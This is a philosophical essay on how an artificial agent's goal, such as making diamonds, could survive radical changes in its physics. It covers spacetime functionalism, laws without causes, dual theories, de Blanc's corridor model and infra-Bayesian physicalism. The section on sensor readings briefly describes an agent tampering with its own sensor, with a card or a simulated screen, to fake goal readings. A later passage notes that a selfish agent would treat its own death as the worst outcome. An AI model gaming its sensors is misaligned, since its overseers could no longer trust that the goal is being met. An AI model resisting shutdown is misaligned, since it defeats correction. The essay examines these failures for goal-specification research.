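Lam and Wüthrich illustrate the worry with "spacetime zombies". They imagine a world with the same non-spatial properties and appearances as ours but no truly spatial quality. If such a world is possible, there must be more to space than its role. They doubt that it is possible, and ask what the spatial quality could be once we have accounted for the order of things and the distances and durations between them. Knox adds that people who believe in special qualities of consciousness can at least appeal to introspection, but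 someone who insists that space is really a container "has only metaphor".

Chalmers concedes more than they do. He thinks we have a primitive concept of Edenic space as well as a functional one, and that a world could lack Edenic space while something else in it perfectly played the role of space. But he thinks we already live in such a world, because relativity leaves no room for absolute shapes. On his view, then, the loss of Edenic space would not be a new consequence of quantum gravity.

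Our knowledge of spheres also fits functionalism better than it first appears to. We know that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its center, but this doesn't tell us what distance is. Yates himself holds a similar view, that spatial concepts can reveal part of the nature of space by getting its structure right.

### Measurements in a world without space

Another objection is that a theory without space would undermine its own evidence. Physicists test theories by reading instruments, for example by checking whether a pointer is at 5 on a dial. If nothing has a location, no pointer has ever been at 5, and the measurements that seemed to support the theory never happened. Philosophers call this the problem of empirical coherence.

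Lam and Wüthrich answer that the pointer has a location as long as something plays the role of location for it, and that the theory's basic ingredients do not need locations. The philosopher Alyssa Ney had criticized a similar move in quantum mechanics, arguing that a hologram shares many features with an object without being that object. Lam and Wüthrich reply that a hologram does not play the object's whole role, because it does not interact with other things as the object would.

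Yates thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If the theory's basic properties play the roles that general relativity gives to distance and location, they are spatial properties, and the theory has space at the basic level. If they don't play those roles, words like "location" fail to refer to them. He applies this to the networks that Lam and Wüthrich describe. Those networks can play the roles only because their links mostly match real nearness, so he sees no need to call them non-spatial.

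Chalmers responds that the realizers can be non-basic properties that depend on basic ones. He regards how they depend on them as an open question. The relation may not be that of parts to a whole, because the philosopher Sam Baron argues that the concept of a part is tied to location. *Physical Coherence and Time's Emergence* (2026) describes a more general worry that standard accounts of emergence already assume spacetime. The problem also affects the diamond sentence, which contains the words "made of". Programmers might have to explain those words in terms of laws, so that a whole is made of certain things if, under the laws, what happens to those things determines what happens to the whole.

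An agent doesn't have to resolve Yates's dilemma. If something plays the role of distance, the agent can use it to identify diamonds, whether or not philosophers would call it spatial. If nothing plays that role even approximately, the theory cannot predict where pointers will be, so measurements give the agent no reason to believe it. The objection therefore helps the case for functional goals, because any theory that instruments can support must contain something that plays the role of space, at least for the instruments.

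The guarantee is weaker for an agent like AIXI, whose only evidence is a stream of data. A hypothesis can predict a webcam's data without containing anything that plays the role of space for the laboratory it films.

### Time and causes

Defining space by what affects what seems to presuppose time, because we normally think that causes come before their effects. If we then define time by causation, we risk a circle. For example, if a cause is defined as the earlier of two events connected by a law, and "earlier" is defined as the relation a cause has to its effect, each definition depends on the other.

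One can avoid the circle by leaving "cause" undefined and explaining time in terms of it. Causal set theory does this by starting with precedence, the relation of which events can influence which. David Malament proved in 1977 that in any reasonably well-behaved spacetime of general relativity, this relation determines the whole geometry except for its scale. Causal set theorists hope to recover the scale by counting events.

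Hans Reichenbach and other philosophers had tried to reduce time to causation decades earlier. Dees acknowledges that their theories faced technical problems, but argues that his own could survive their failure because it draws on more facts. Their theories used only facts about whether a signal could pass between two events, while the laws determine much more, including what would happen if a signal did pass.

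Dees relies on physical necessity instead of causation, and distinguishes time from space by how the laws work, without using the word "before". If the laws are deterministic, a complete description of the world at one moment settles what happens at every other moment, but a complete description of one room does not settle what is happening next door.

If the laws work equally well in both directions of time, as Newton's do, the difference does not show which direction is the future. A goal with a deadline would need to specify this, and programmers could do so by example, defining "later" as the direction from the agent's oldest record to its newest.

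Lam and Wüthrich respond to the objection by allowing roles that are not causal, such as a property's place in the structure of a theory. But a role stated in purely mathematical terms would be open to Newman's objection, so the description of a role has to keep some term for laws or dependence.

People who think that laws and causes make no sense without time can keep "before" in the base and define only space by its role. Their definition would be useless in a physics without time, so it would work in loop quantum gravity only if that theory provided some kind of time. The next section covers the separate question of whether causation belongs in fundamental physics.

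### The word "tetrahedral"

The diamond sentence requires each W, or carbon atom, to have four neighbors at the corners of a tetrahedron. Removing the spatial words from this clause takes two steps. The first is to replace the shape with distances. The four neighbors are all equally far from the W in the middle, and all equally far from each other. In ordinary three-dimensional space, only a regular tetrahedron fits this description. At the corners of a square, for example, two of the six pairs of neighbors would be farther apart than the rest. The neighbors are therefore √(8/3), or about 1.63, times as far from each other as from the middle W. This description uses no unit of length, so the diamonds on Doubled Earth fit it too.

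The second step is to replace distance with its role in physics. All carbon nuclei have the same charge, so the direct electrical influence between two of them depends only on how far apart they are, and decreases with the square of the distance. Since the square of √(8/3) is 8/3, the tetrahedral arrangement becomes:

> There is a kind of influence such that any two of a W's four neighbors influence each other 3/8 as strongly as the W influences each of them.

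The new clause contains words for influence and quantity but none for space. It could be false, because a square arrangement would give two different strengths among the neighbors. It also has to be part of a longer sentence that identifies the right kind of influence, since another kind might happen to show the same ratio.

The clause refers to different things depending on which scenario is true. In a Newtonian world, it refers to an absolute shape. In a causal set, it would refer to a pattern in how an enormous number of events precede one another, and in a simulated world, to a pattern in the computation. The simulated case raises further problems for an agent's goal.

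In a relativistic world, an object's measured shape depends on how the observer is moving. An agent flying past a diamond at 0.6 times the speed of light would measure the crystal as shorter along the direction of motion, and its tetrahedra would no longer be regular. If the agent relied on these measurements, it could change the amount of diamond it counted in the universe just by accelerating. The programmers should define diamond by the shape a crystal has for an observer moving along with it.

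The agent could proceed in stages, using a method that Chalmers describes following a suggestion of Yates's, instead of deriving crystals directly from events or nodes. It would replace the spatial terms of general relativity with variables, then look for whatever structure in the new theory plays their full role. Once it found what plays the role of distance, it could keep using the diamond sentence.

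The new theory might instead contain one structure that governs how objects move when no force acts on them and another that governs rulers and clocks. Chalmers thinks an argument about which was really spacetime would be largely verbal. The choice would still matter for the agent, because a crystal might be tetrahedral according to one structure but not the other. The programmers would probably want whichever structure governs how atoms interact, since those interactions make a diamond hard.

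Such a conflict is unlikely at the scale of a crystal. Neighboring carbon atoms in a diamond are about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters apart. Physicists expect space to break down near the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meters, smaller by a factor of roughly 10²⁵. Any theory that agrees with existing measurements must therefore contain something that behaves almost exactly like distance at the scale of atoms. "Tetrahedral" might lose its meaning near the center of a black hole, where no diamond could survive.

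## If causation, laws or a fundamental level go

An agent can recover distance from a physics without space only if that physics still contains laws or causes that the definition of distance can use. Chalmers's base keeps words for laws and causes because a purely logical description would be trivial, and keeps "fundamental" to mark what the description has to list. The first premise of the argument for a stable goal was that the base can describe the world whatever physics turns out to be true. That premise might fail if a new physics had no use for laws, causation or a fundamental level, and causation is the most at risk of the three.

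### A physics without causes

In *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, Bertrand Russell (1913) urged philosophers to stop using the word "cause". He wrote that they all took causation to be a basic assumption of science, even though the word never occurs in an advanced science such as gravitational astronomy.

The traditional "law of causality" holds that whenever an event of one kind occurs, an event of another kind follows after a certain interval. Russell gave the example of putting a penny in a ticket machine. However short the interval, an earthquake might stop the ticket from coming out. One could add to the description of the cause that there is no earthquake or any other possible interference, but the description would then cover so much of the world that the event would probably never happen twice.

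An astronomer who knows the positions of the planets at two instants can in theory calculate their positions at any other instant, earlier or later. Russell concluded that nothing in such a system is a cause or an effect, and that "there is merely a formula". The formula works in both directions, so the future determines the past in the same sense that the past determines the future.

Russell's argument does little damage to the base, because Russell's formula is a law, and Chalmers had already settled on "it is a law of nature that" as his basic term and recovered causes from laws. In a comment on Panu Raatikainen's *Critical notice of Chalmers, Constructing the World (2012)*, Chalmers wrote that "nomic or causal conditionals" would keep a Ramsey sentence from being trivial, so laws alone should be enough.

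Laws can also do much of what people expect causes to do. Chen (2023) explains in *Laws of Physics* that they support claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose every coin in someone's pocket is silver. It doesn't follow that a copper coin would have been silver if it had been in the pocket, because the pattern is an accident. But an ice cube would have melted if someone had put it in hot tea, and the laws make this true. To check, one considers the histories that the laws permit in which the cube goes into the tea, and sees whether it melts in all or most of them.

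The part of the diamond sentence that described a tetrahedron by the strength of influences can be rewritten without a word for causes. If one of a carbon atom's four neighbors had had a slightly greater nuclear charge, the direct electrical force on each of the other three would have differed by 3/8 as much as the force on the central atom. This compares histories that the laws permit.

Replacing "cause" with "law" does lose the difference between past and future. Russell pointed out that our present wishes depend on the past, so if our wishes were different, the past would have been different too. In a deterministic world whose laws work in both directions of time, two permitted histories that differ now must also differ at every earlier time. An agent that wanted as much diamond as possible across all of history might press a button because the histories in which it does so contain more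 ancient diamonds. A person who thinks in terms of causes would ignore those diamonds, since nobody can affect them now. Programmers who keep only "law" would have to tell the agent which facts to hold fixed when it compares actions, and Chen cites several rival proposals for doing this. The agent would still know which things are diamonds, though, because the difficulty is about how to choose an action.

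### Causes in everyday life

Russell accepted that striking a match usually lights it. He called a system practically isolated if nothing likely to happen elsewhere would make much difference to it for a while, and he treated ordinary causes and effects as the simplest examples of such systems. A press that turns hot graphite into diamond is practically isolated, because little outside it affects the diamond while it forms. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* describes a current version of this position, neo-Russellianism, which holds that causation is real but exists only above the level of fundamental physics.

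Everyday causes would be enough for several of Chalmers's definitions, such as that of "red", and for most of an agent's plans. They are less useful as a starting point, because an agent that has just adopted a new physics doesn't yet know what in it corresponds to presses or people. The agent has to use the laws to find these before it can work out what they cause.

Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that causation exists only in fundamental physics. Ladyman (2008), in *Structural Realism and the Relationship between the Special Sciences and Physics*, says this would give us reason to doubt that large objects exist. Anyone who accepted both this view and Russell's argument would have to conclude that there are no causes at any level. A reasoner who knew the laws and the arrangement of the atoms could still tell where the diamonds were. The diamond sentence does not require a stone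 to have any effects beyond those of its atoms.

### Events in no definite order

In Russell's astronomy, events at least happen in a definite order. Some quantum experiments may be exceptions. Costa, Rubino and colleagues (2026), in *Indefinite Quantum Causality*, review work on the quantum switch, in which a single photon passes through two devices, A and B, that each change its polarization. On one path it meets A first, and on the other it meets B first. Quantum theory allows the photon to be in a superposition of the two paths, and its final state is then:

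(|0⟩ ⊗ U_B U_A|ψ⟩ + |1⟩ ⊗ U_A U_B|ψ⟩) / √2

Here |ψ⟩ is the initial polarization, U_A and U_B are the changes devices A and B make, and |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the paths. The state combines the first term, in which A acts before B, with the second, in which B acts before A.

Someone might suspect that each photon really takes one path and nobody knows which. Richter, Antesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Experimental Device-Independent Verification of Indefinite Causal Order*, tested this using an inequality by van der Lugt, Barrett and Chiribella. The test adds the success rates of two games, which use a second photon entangled with the one in the switch:

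- **The order game.** Each device in the switch tries to send a bit to the other, and only the device that the photon reaches second can receive one reliably. A measurement of the second photon, by a party called Bob, has to indicate which device that was. The highest possible score is 1.
- **The correlation game.** Bob and another party, Charlie, who measures the first photon after the switch, each receive a bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both received a 1 and match otherwise.

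If every run has a definite order and Bob's result always reveals it, then something already settled determines his result. By Bell's theorem, he and Charlie can then win the second game at most three quarters of the time, so the total cannot exceed 1.75. Quantum theory allows about 1.854. The team measured 1.833, 18 standard deviations above the limit. *Experimental violation of a Bell-like inequality for causal order* (2025) reports exceeding the same limit by 5.7 standard deviations.

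The Vienna experiment had loopholes. It detected only about 1 percent of the photons, and because the equipment stood on a single table and Bob's measurement came first, his result could in principle have influenced the rest. Richter and colleagues also report that physicists disagree about whether such experiments produce an indefinite order or merely simulate one.

That disagreement is largely about what counts as an event. *A map of indefinite causal order* (2025) presents the objection that a genuine switch should have only two events, whereas this one occupies four points in spacetime, since the photon can reach A early or late and B early or late. Those four points have a definite order. Alternatively, one can count each device's action as a single event, because the photon passes through it once. Costa and colleagues add that some experiments used photons so spread out in time that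 their early and late passages almost completely overlapped. But they accept that every experiment so far can also be described as a quantum state evolving through ordinary spacetime. According to *Simulating Noncausality with Quantum Control of Causal Orders* (2025), those who define events by their place in spacetime think that a genuine case would require a superposition of gravitational fields.

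If such cases exist, a base with "cause" as its basic term is in trouble, because for some pairs of events there would be no fact about which one could influence the other. A base with "law" is not. Physicists who study indefinite order calculate the probability of getting result *a* at one place and *b* at another with a single formula:

P(*a*, *b*) = Tr[(M_a ⊗ N_b)ᵀ W]

M_a and N_b represent what happens at the two places, and W, the process matrix, represents how the places are connected. Unlike the standard rules of quantum theory, this formula does not require the physicist to know whether one measurement comes before the other. It is still a law about chances, and the nomic vocabulary includes both laws and chances. The shape and composition of a diamond also do not depend on the order of any two events, though a deadline for making one would.

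### Laws that constrain or summarize

Without "cause", the base relies heavily on "law", so it matters how much "law" presupposes. Many people imagine that laws produce each state of the world from the one before. If they are right, a physics without time could not have laws.

Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, argue that laws need not produce later moments from earlier ones. On their view, a law permits some complete histories of the universe and excludes others, much as the rules of sudoku determine which finished grids are allowed but not the order in which the squares are filled in. Einstein's equation for gravity, in its usual form, relates the curvature of spacetime to its contents without producing one moment from another. The Past Hypothesis, another candidate for a law, requires only that the universe have very low entropy at one end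 of its history.

Laws of this kind could hold in a world with no time at the basic level, or in one with loops in time. They are also enough for the rewritten diamond sentence, because comparing nuclear charges only requires a distinction between histories the laws permit and histories they exclude. On this weaker conception, "law" is therefore a safer word than "cause" and still useful for defining a goal.

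Humeans, such as Lewis, think that nothing governs the world and that laws only summarize what happens in it. Physics still has laws on this view. Humeans and their opponents can accept the same equations, and an agent could use those equations to find carbon whichever side is right. The difference matters to programmers who want to remove "law" from the base by defining laws, as Lewis does, in terms of the best summary.

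Chen and Goldstein explain why that definition must restrict which words a summary can use. Let F be a word that applies to all the things in our world and to nothing else. "Everything is F" is then extremely short and conveys as much as a list of every fact, so it would be a better summary than Maxwell's equations. Lewis excluded it by requiring that the summary use only words for natural properties. So if the programmers used this definition to remove "law" from the base, they would have to add "natural".

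They would also have to keep space and time, or some other basic pattern for the laws to summarize, so they could not follow Dees in defining space by its role in the laws. A Humean base that includes space would therefore be at risk if quantum gravity showed that space is not fundamental, while Chalmers's base would not face that risk. The laws could instead summarize a pattern that the new physics does contain, such as which events precede which in a causal set.

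A few philosophers go further. Chen and Goldstein mention Nancy Cartwright, who thinks laws form a patchwork and hold at most under suitable conditions, and Bas van Fraassen, who thinks there are no laws of nature. A patchwork would be enough for making diamonds if one of the patches covered atoms. If there are no laws at all, programmers might try "formula" instead of "law", but Russell noticed that every possible universe obeys some formula, perhaps an infinitely complicated one, because a particle's position is some function of time however it moves. Russell's point is much like Newman's objection, with formulas in place of relations.

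To avoid it, the formulas in the base would have to be simple and use natural properties, which would make them close to Lewis's laws. These formulas would still be enough to work out "diamond" as long as the world had simple regularities. An agent in a world without such regularities could not predict the results of its actions, so it would have no use for a definition of diamond.

### No bottom level

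Chalmers's world-sentence lists the fundamental things and then states that there are no others. Many metaphysicians assume that there must be fundamental things, because otherwise everything would depend on ever smaller things and nothing could exist in the first place. Jonathan Schaffer challenged this assumption in 2003, partly from the history of science. Chemists' atoms turned out to have nuclei, nuclei to contain protons and neutrons, and these to contain quarks, so one might expect the series to continue without end.

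*Physics Without Fundamentality* (McKenzie 2012) finds Schaffer's argument inadequate and looks for better evidence in particular theories. Its first case is S-matrix theory, an account of the strong nuclear force in which no basic set of particles makes up the rest. Its second is effective field theory, the framework behind Carroll's argument about everyday physics. McKenzie argues that, under certain assumptions, physicists would need an infinite tower of effective theories with no final laws at the bottom. She does not claim that our world is definitely like this. In *Ontic Structural Realism* (McKenzie 2017), she calls the related idea of "structures all the way down" arguably coherent but says there was no empirical reason to believe it.

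If the levels never end, the list of fundamental things is empty. It is then true that nothing outside the list is fundamental, but this no longer rules out angels, because an angel could be made of smaller and smaller parts forever.

The older "that's all" clause in PQTI avoids this, since it doesn't mention a bottom level. The rest of the description still has to start at some level. It could start with nuclei and electrons and add that anything below them affects diamonds only through them. Carroll's argument about the Core Theory gives some reason to believe this for everyday matter. The description would be incomplete, so it wouldn't satisfy the premise about describing the whole world, but it would be enough to identify diamonds.

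A complete description may be possible even without a bottom level. McKenzie found that her arguments against a bottom level work only if one treats certain physical principles as fundamental. A short statement of such principles might describe infinitely many levels, just as a short rule can specify all the digits of 0.333..., although a complete description would also have to include how things are actually arranged. "Fundamental" would then apply to principles instead of things, and "law" could often be used in its place.

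The word is also used to limit the properties that a Ramsey sentence can use, so that arbitrary collections don't count. This doesn't require a fundamental level either. Chen and Goldstein report a suggestion by Michael Hicks and Schaffer that the best summary of the world should use properties that are as natural as possible, even if they aren't perfectly natural. Having six units of nuclear charge could be more natural than being a carbon atom in Africa even if neither property were basic.

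### Two theories of one world

In each of these cases, physics removes something from the description, whereas a duality provides two descriptions where the agent expected one. De Haro Ollé defines a duality as an isomorphism between theories. Roughly, each state and quantity in one theory has a partner in the other, with the same values and the same laws of change. For example, the version of string theory with a circle of radius *R* is dual to the version with a circle of radius 1/*R*.

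The most famous duality is AdS/CFT, which Juan Maldacena proposed in 1997. In its best-known form, one theory describes strings and gravity in a curved space, and the other describes quantum fields without gravity on that space's boundary, which has fewer dimensions. A black hole in the interior corresponds to something like a hot gas on the boundary, and an object's depth in the interior corresponds to the size of a pattern on the boundary. The interior is curved differently from our universe, so this pair of theories does not describe our world, but some other pair might.

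A complete fundamental description of such a world could list either strings or boundary fields, and the two descriptions could give space different numbers of dimensions. Suppose an agent gives each theory a probability of 0.5 and searches each one literally for nuclei in a tetrahedral arrangement. One action would produce one diamond according to the interior theory and none according to the boundary theory, while another action would do the reverse. Both actions score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Because the theories make the same predictions, no experiment could help the agent choose between the actions.

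One reply is to count only the structure that the two theories share. For example, a list of masses in grams and a list in ounces contain different numbers, but both show that one stone is twice as heavy as another. Sider, in *The Tools of Metaphysics and the Metaphysics of Science*, describes a view on which such relations are more fundamental than the individual values. Dual theories similarly assign the same values to matched quantities and the same changes in them over time, but differ in the number of dimensions and in which things are basic.

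The theories share enough to identify diamonds if the definition uses roles and doesn't require whatever fills them to be fundamental. The interior theory contains a relation that plays the role of distance between nuclei. The duality matches it with some complicated relation among the boundary fields that plays the same role, so both theories imply that the first action makes a diamond. A tetrahedral pattern in the boundary's own space might also seem to qualify. The agent can use the charcoal in the drawer to choose between the two candidates, because under either theory it should look for whatever is related to the charcoal in the right way.

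An isomorphism doesn't by itself show that two descriptions are about the same thing. A weight on a spring obeys *m* *x*″ = −*k* *x*, where *x* is its displacement and *x*″ its acceleration. The charge *q* in a simple electric circuit obeys *L* *q*″ = −*q*/*C*, which has the same form, but anyone can tell the spring from the circuit by looking at them. De Haro Ollé therefore counts dual theories as physically equivalent only if they meet two further conditions. Each theory's interpretation must come from within the theory, and neither theory can be extendable to cover anything more. A theory of the whole world could meet the second condition, because nothing would be left outside it that could be used to tell the two descriptions apart.

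Sider is dissatisfied with what he calls quotienting, which is declaring two theories equivalent without explaining what the world is like in itself. That complaint is reasonable about metaphysics, but an agent could manage with two bases and a translation between them. Chalmers allows that several bases might be equally small, and his *Glossary* suggests treating a scenario as a set of equivalent sentences. If an ideal reasoner could derive each dual description from the other, apart from its claims about what is fundamental, the agent could treat them as one scenario with one probability.

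Having several bases is harmless only when the goal is met to the same degree under each of them. The amount of diamond should be the same under all of them, but the number of elementary particles may differ, since in some dualities the elementary particles of one theory correspond to composite objects in the other. An agent meant to make as many elementary particles as possible would then have two incompatible totals to maximize. Its programmers would have to choose between them, since no discovery in physics could settle which one to use.

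## Tying the structure to the right things for an artificial agent

A description of structure needs some connection to the world, and in Chalmers's mixed base, experience provides much of that connection. "Red", for example, refers to whatever normally causes reddish experiences. An artificial agent may have no experiences, or its programmers may not know how to use them in a definition. De Blanc's paper on ontological crises gives a small example of how an agent could manage without them, by carrying its goal from one world model to another using only its commands, its sensor readings and the way its location changes.

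### A corridor with one more location

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations in a row. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor distinguishes only the left end, the right end and anywhere in between. The goal is to stand at the right end, so the utility function assigns a utility of 1 to that location and 0 to the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. Its utility function covers only four, but most people would still want it to stand at the right end.

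To get this answer from a general method, de Blanc looks for a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each of the five new locations, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each of the original four. The agent can then value a new location at the average value of the old locations it corresponds to. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from the old model to the new one, but it may not exactly reverse φ.

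Good maps allow each model to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what moving left will do in the five-location corridor. It can translate its location into the old model with φ, apply the old model's rule for moving left, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. Let T₀ and T₁ be the old and new rules for an action, and let A₀ and A₁ be the rules for which reading each location produces. The maps should then make these approximately true:

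φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁

A₀ φ ≈ A₁

The new model should predict the old one in the same way. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a predicted probability distribution is exactly right and grows as the prediction gets worse. He adds the divergences for both actions and the sensor, in both directions, and looks for the maps with the smallest total.

His search program started from random values and kept making small improvements. It got stuck at several different answers. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

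| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end corresponds to the old right end with a value of 1, so the agent stays where most people would want it. The map splits the new middle location almost equally between two old ones. If the four old locations had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The map loses little information, since translating an old location into the new model and back returns the same location with a probability of 1 at the ends and about 0.85 in between.

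De Blanc hoped programmers could use such a method to translate a goal into a family of models before turning the agent on. His own version is too slow for large models, and he did not say how to handle continuous ones. He also did not say what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors. This gap is more serious than it seems, because the method assumes that each command and each reading keeps its label from one model to the next.

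### The mirror image

De Blanc's paper doesn't include the following derivation, which shows what happens without those labels. Suppose someone moves the agent into a new body with two unlabeled commands and three unlabeled sensor readings. By trying the commands, the agent learns how each one moves it through the five locations and which reading each location produces. It doesn't know which command corresponds to the old "left", so it has to match the commands and readings, as well as the locations, to the old ones. It chooses the combination with the smallest total mismatch.

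Let J be the operation that reverses the order of the four old locations, so that the first becomes the fourth and the second becomes the third. In a reversed corridor, moving left becomes moving right:

J T₀(left) J = T₀(right)

Reversing the corridor also swaps the readings for the two ends and leaves the middle reading alone. Now replace φ with Jφ, and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹J. The prediction based on the old command "left" becomes:

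φ⁻¹ J T₀(left) J φ = φ⁻¹ T₀(right) φ

This is exactly what the original maps predicted for "right", so the agent can pair the old "left" with the new command that moves it right, and the old reading for the left end with the new reading for the right end. Every mismatch stays the same size, so the mirror image fits just as well as the original.

The two maps give different goals. Under the mirror image, the old right end corresponds to the new left end, so the left end is worth 1 and everywhere else 0. A search that starts from random values could find either map. If it found the mirror image, the agent would go to the wrong end, and it could not detect the mistake from its two models.

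One label is enough to prevent this. If the agent knows which new command is "left", it can rule out the mirror image, which predicts movement in the wrong direction. Knowing which reading means the right end also works, because the mirror image predicts the wrong reading there. A lopsided corridor would also help, such as one with a door near the left end that appears in both models.

The corridor models are less empty than the descriptions in Newman's objection because they specify what each command would do from each location, but they still can't distinguish left from right. The sign of electric charge raised the same problem, which a programmer could solve by pointing to a rubbed glass rod. An agent needs a similar reference to tie the structure to the right things.

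### Sensor readings and their causes

Sensor readings are the most durable candidate, though an agent whose goal is to get certain readings may tamper with its sensor. In the corridor example, de Blanc used them only to work out which location was which. Using them this way is safer, but an agent could still find ways to exploit it.

The new model could include a sixth state, in which a card in front of the sensor makes it report the right end wherever the agent is. A method that considered only readings would match this state with the old right end. De Blanc's method also considers the rules for movement, which count against the match because moving left changes the reading at the real right end but not behind the card. The method therefore gives some protection against crude tricks, but it would not protect against a screen that showed a corridor and responded to the agent's commands. A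 screen showing a corridor with four locations would even match the old model better than the real corridor, which has five.

Programmers could also define the goal by what caused certain readings in the past. For example, they could take a thousand pictures of diamonds before turning the agent on, and define diamond as the kind of thing that caused those pictures. The agent could later put anything in front of its webcam without changing what caused the original thousand. The pictures would serve the same purpose as the charcoal in the drawer, but the agent would have them in its memory.

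A picture has many causes, though, including the stone, the light, the lens and the electrical activity in the camera's chip. Putnam faced a similar choice when he asked what "tree" would refer to for a brain in a vat whose experiences all come from a computer. His candidates included the trees in the image, the electronic impulses that cause the experiences, and features of the program. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), Chalmers replies that a causal connection is not enough for a word to refer to something. Real chemical processes led chemists to talk about phlogiston, but the word referred to nothing. The definition of diamond therefore needs to specify a role as well as a cause. "The kind of thing that has this crystal structure and caused these pictures" excludes the lens and the chip.

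If a few of the thousand pictures showed glass by mistake, "diamond or glass" would fit all of them, but "diamond" would fit only most. Chalmers considers the same objection to his definition of color. If red is whatever normally causes reddish experiences, the best match might seem to be a list of every property that has ever caused one, and then nobody could be wrong about what is red. He answers that such a list is not a natural property, and that we look for a balance between naturalness and how normally a property causes the experience. He admits he has no exact account of this balance. Programmers would have to supply one or make sure every picture was correct.

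### Human experience

Chalmers suggests defining "red" by its usual effect on the speaker's own experience, or perhaps on that of the speaker's community. Programmers could instead define it by its usual effect on the experience of human beings in general. The agent would not need to have the experiences itself, just as a colorblind printer can learn which inks customers see as red. Like Mary in her black-and-white room, it would know about human experience only by description, but that might be enough to identify the things humans see as red.

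To use this anchor, the agent first has to find the human beings in its new world model. If it identifies them as things made of carbon, its goals again depend on physical concepts that the new model may lack. It also has to assume that they have experiences. Helton (2023) argues that Chalmers's structuralism does not vindicate our knowledge of other minds, even when combined with a functionalist account of minds.

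Chalmers accepts that a simulated world might reproduce everyone's behavior but not everyone's experience. He says that "there is a square object in front of me" could still be true if everyone else were a zombie. That answer works for him because his own experiences help define "square". An agent without experiences would have to rely on those of the people around it, and if those people were zombies, the description "whatever causes experiences of redness in human beings" would refer to nothing.

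Referring to what people say and do would be safer, because the agent can observe that whether or not anyone is conscious. A definition of diamond could use the stones that jewelers called diamonds before the agent started running. Behavior would be a poor substitute if the goal were to prevent pain, because the programmers care about the experience itself.

### Programs that are running

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel propose an anchor that depends on neither sensors nor experience. They begin with a problem for agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses are about their own data. Such an agent prefers simple hypotheses, meaning those that are easy to describe in terms of its data. It might therefore take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics will change if every pixel of its camera turns black, and fear someone throwing a towel over the lens.

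A rule that translates each physical theory into the terms of the goal leads to the same problem. If the translation is part of the hypothesis, a strange law about the goal's objects adds little to the length of the hypothesis's description. In one of Kosoy and Appel's examples, a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red. They avoid such translations by making value depend on which computations the physical universe runs. Hypotheses may differ on whether the world contains atoms or fields, but the question of what a given program outputs is the same under all of them.

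Infra-Bayesian physicalism requires a definition of what it means for the universe to run a computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which revises the theory, uses the example of 7 × 9. Suppose the physical world would be the same whether the answer was 63 or 42. Then nobody can have entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine. If the state of the physical world is consistent with only one answer, the computation is running somewhere. Labeling the states of a wall as steps in the calculation after the fact would not pass this test, because those states don't depend on the answer.

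The agent is "infra-Bayesian", meaning that its beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it picks the action with the best worst case across the set. A function called the bridge transform turns the agent's beliefs about how physics and computations are related into beliefs about which computations are running.

For an agent that makes diamonds, Kosoy and Appel say the relevant computations are simulations of the physics used to define "diamonds". They work out a similar case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent's goal there is to maximize the number of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. A stretch of the game's history counts only if it includes all the earlier cells that affect it, so the agent can't get credit for a glider without the events that lead up to it.

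The definition of diamond still depends on physics, because someone has to write the physics of diamonds into a program. If the program simulates today's chemistry and the true laws turn out to be slightly different, it is unclear whether a real diamond runs that program. The theory allows a computation to be partly realized, but programmers would have to decide how much is enough to count as diamond.

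The theory also doesn't distinguish between a diamond and an exact simulation of one, since both run the relevant computation. The agent could therefore do all its work by simulating diamonds in a data center. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* accepts the corresponding conclusion about people: whether the computation runs in a brain or in "a supercomputer under Siberia" makes no difference in itself. Many people would find that easier to accept about a mind than about a diamond. Exact duplicates are another problem for this goal. Running a computation twice doesn't change which computations are running, so a second run of exactly the same simulated diamond would add nothing.

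The original theory is also limited by its monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. A selfish agent would have to regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and always welcome more copies of itself. Programmers also couldn't give an agent the goal of preventing a painful experience, because running the computation for that experience could never count against a plan. About a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* appeared, one of its authors posted a review alongside it, calling the principle's conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

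The 2025 revision removes the principle by considering only the possibilities in which no more computations are running than the agent's beliefs require. The drawback is that an agent that knows nothing about how physics is related to computation becomes certain that they are unrelated, so learning more can add possibilities that it had already excluded. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has proved that an agent of this kind would learn to act well from experience.

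### Simulated diamonds

Chalmers's view allows a simulation to contain real diamonds, but only for those who have always lived in it. If we discovered that our world was a computer simulation, he thinks we should conclude that ordinary objects are real and that we have learned what they are made of. As he put it on the website Serious Science, "The tables and chairs around me are all made of bits", and the same would be true of our diamonds.

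Chalmers reaches a different verdict about simulations that we build ourselves. The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, and someone could in principle simulate it perfectly on circuits that weigh a few grams. He agrees that nothing in the computer would then have that mass. The simulated building would have a different property, virtual mass, which plays the same role inside the simulation.

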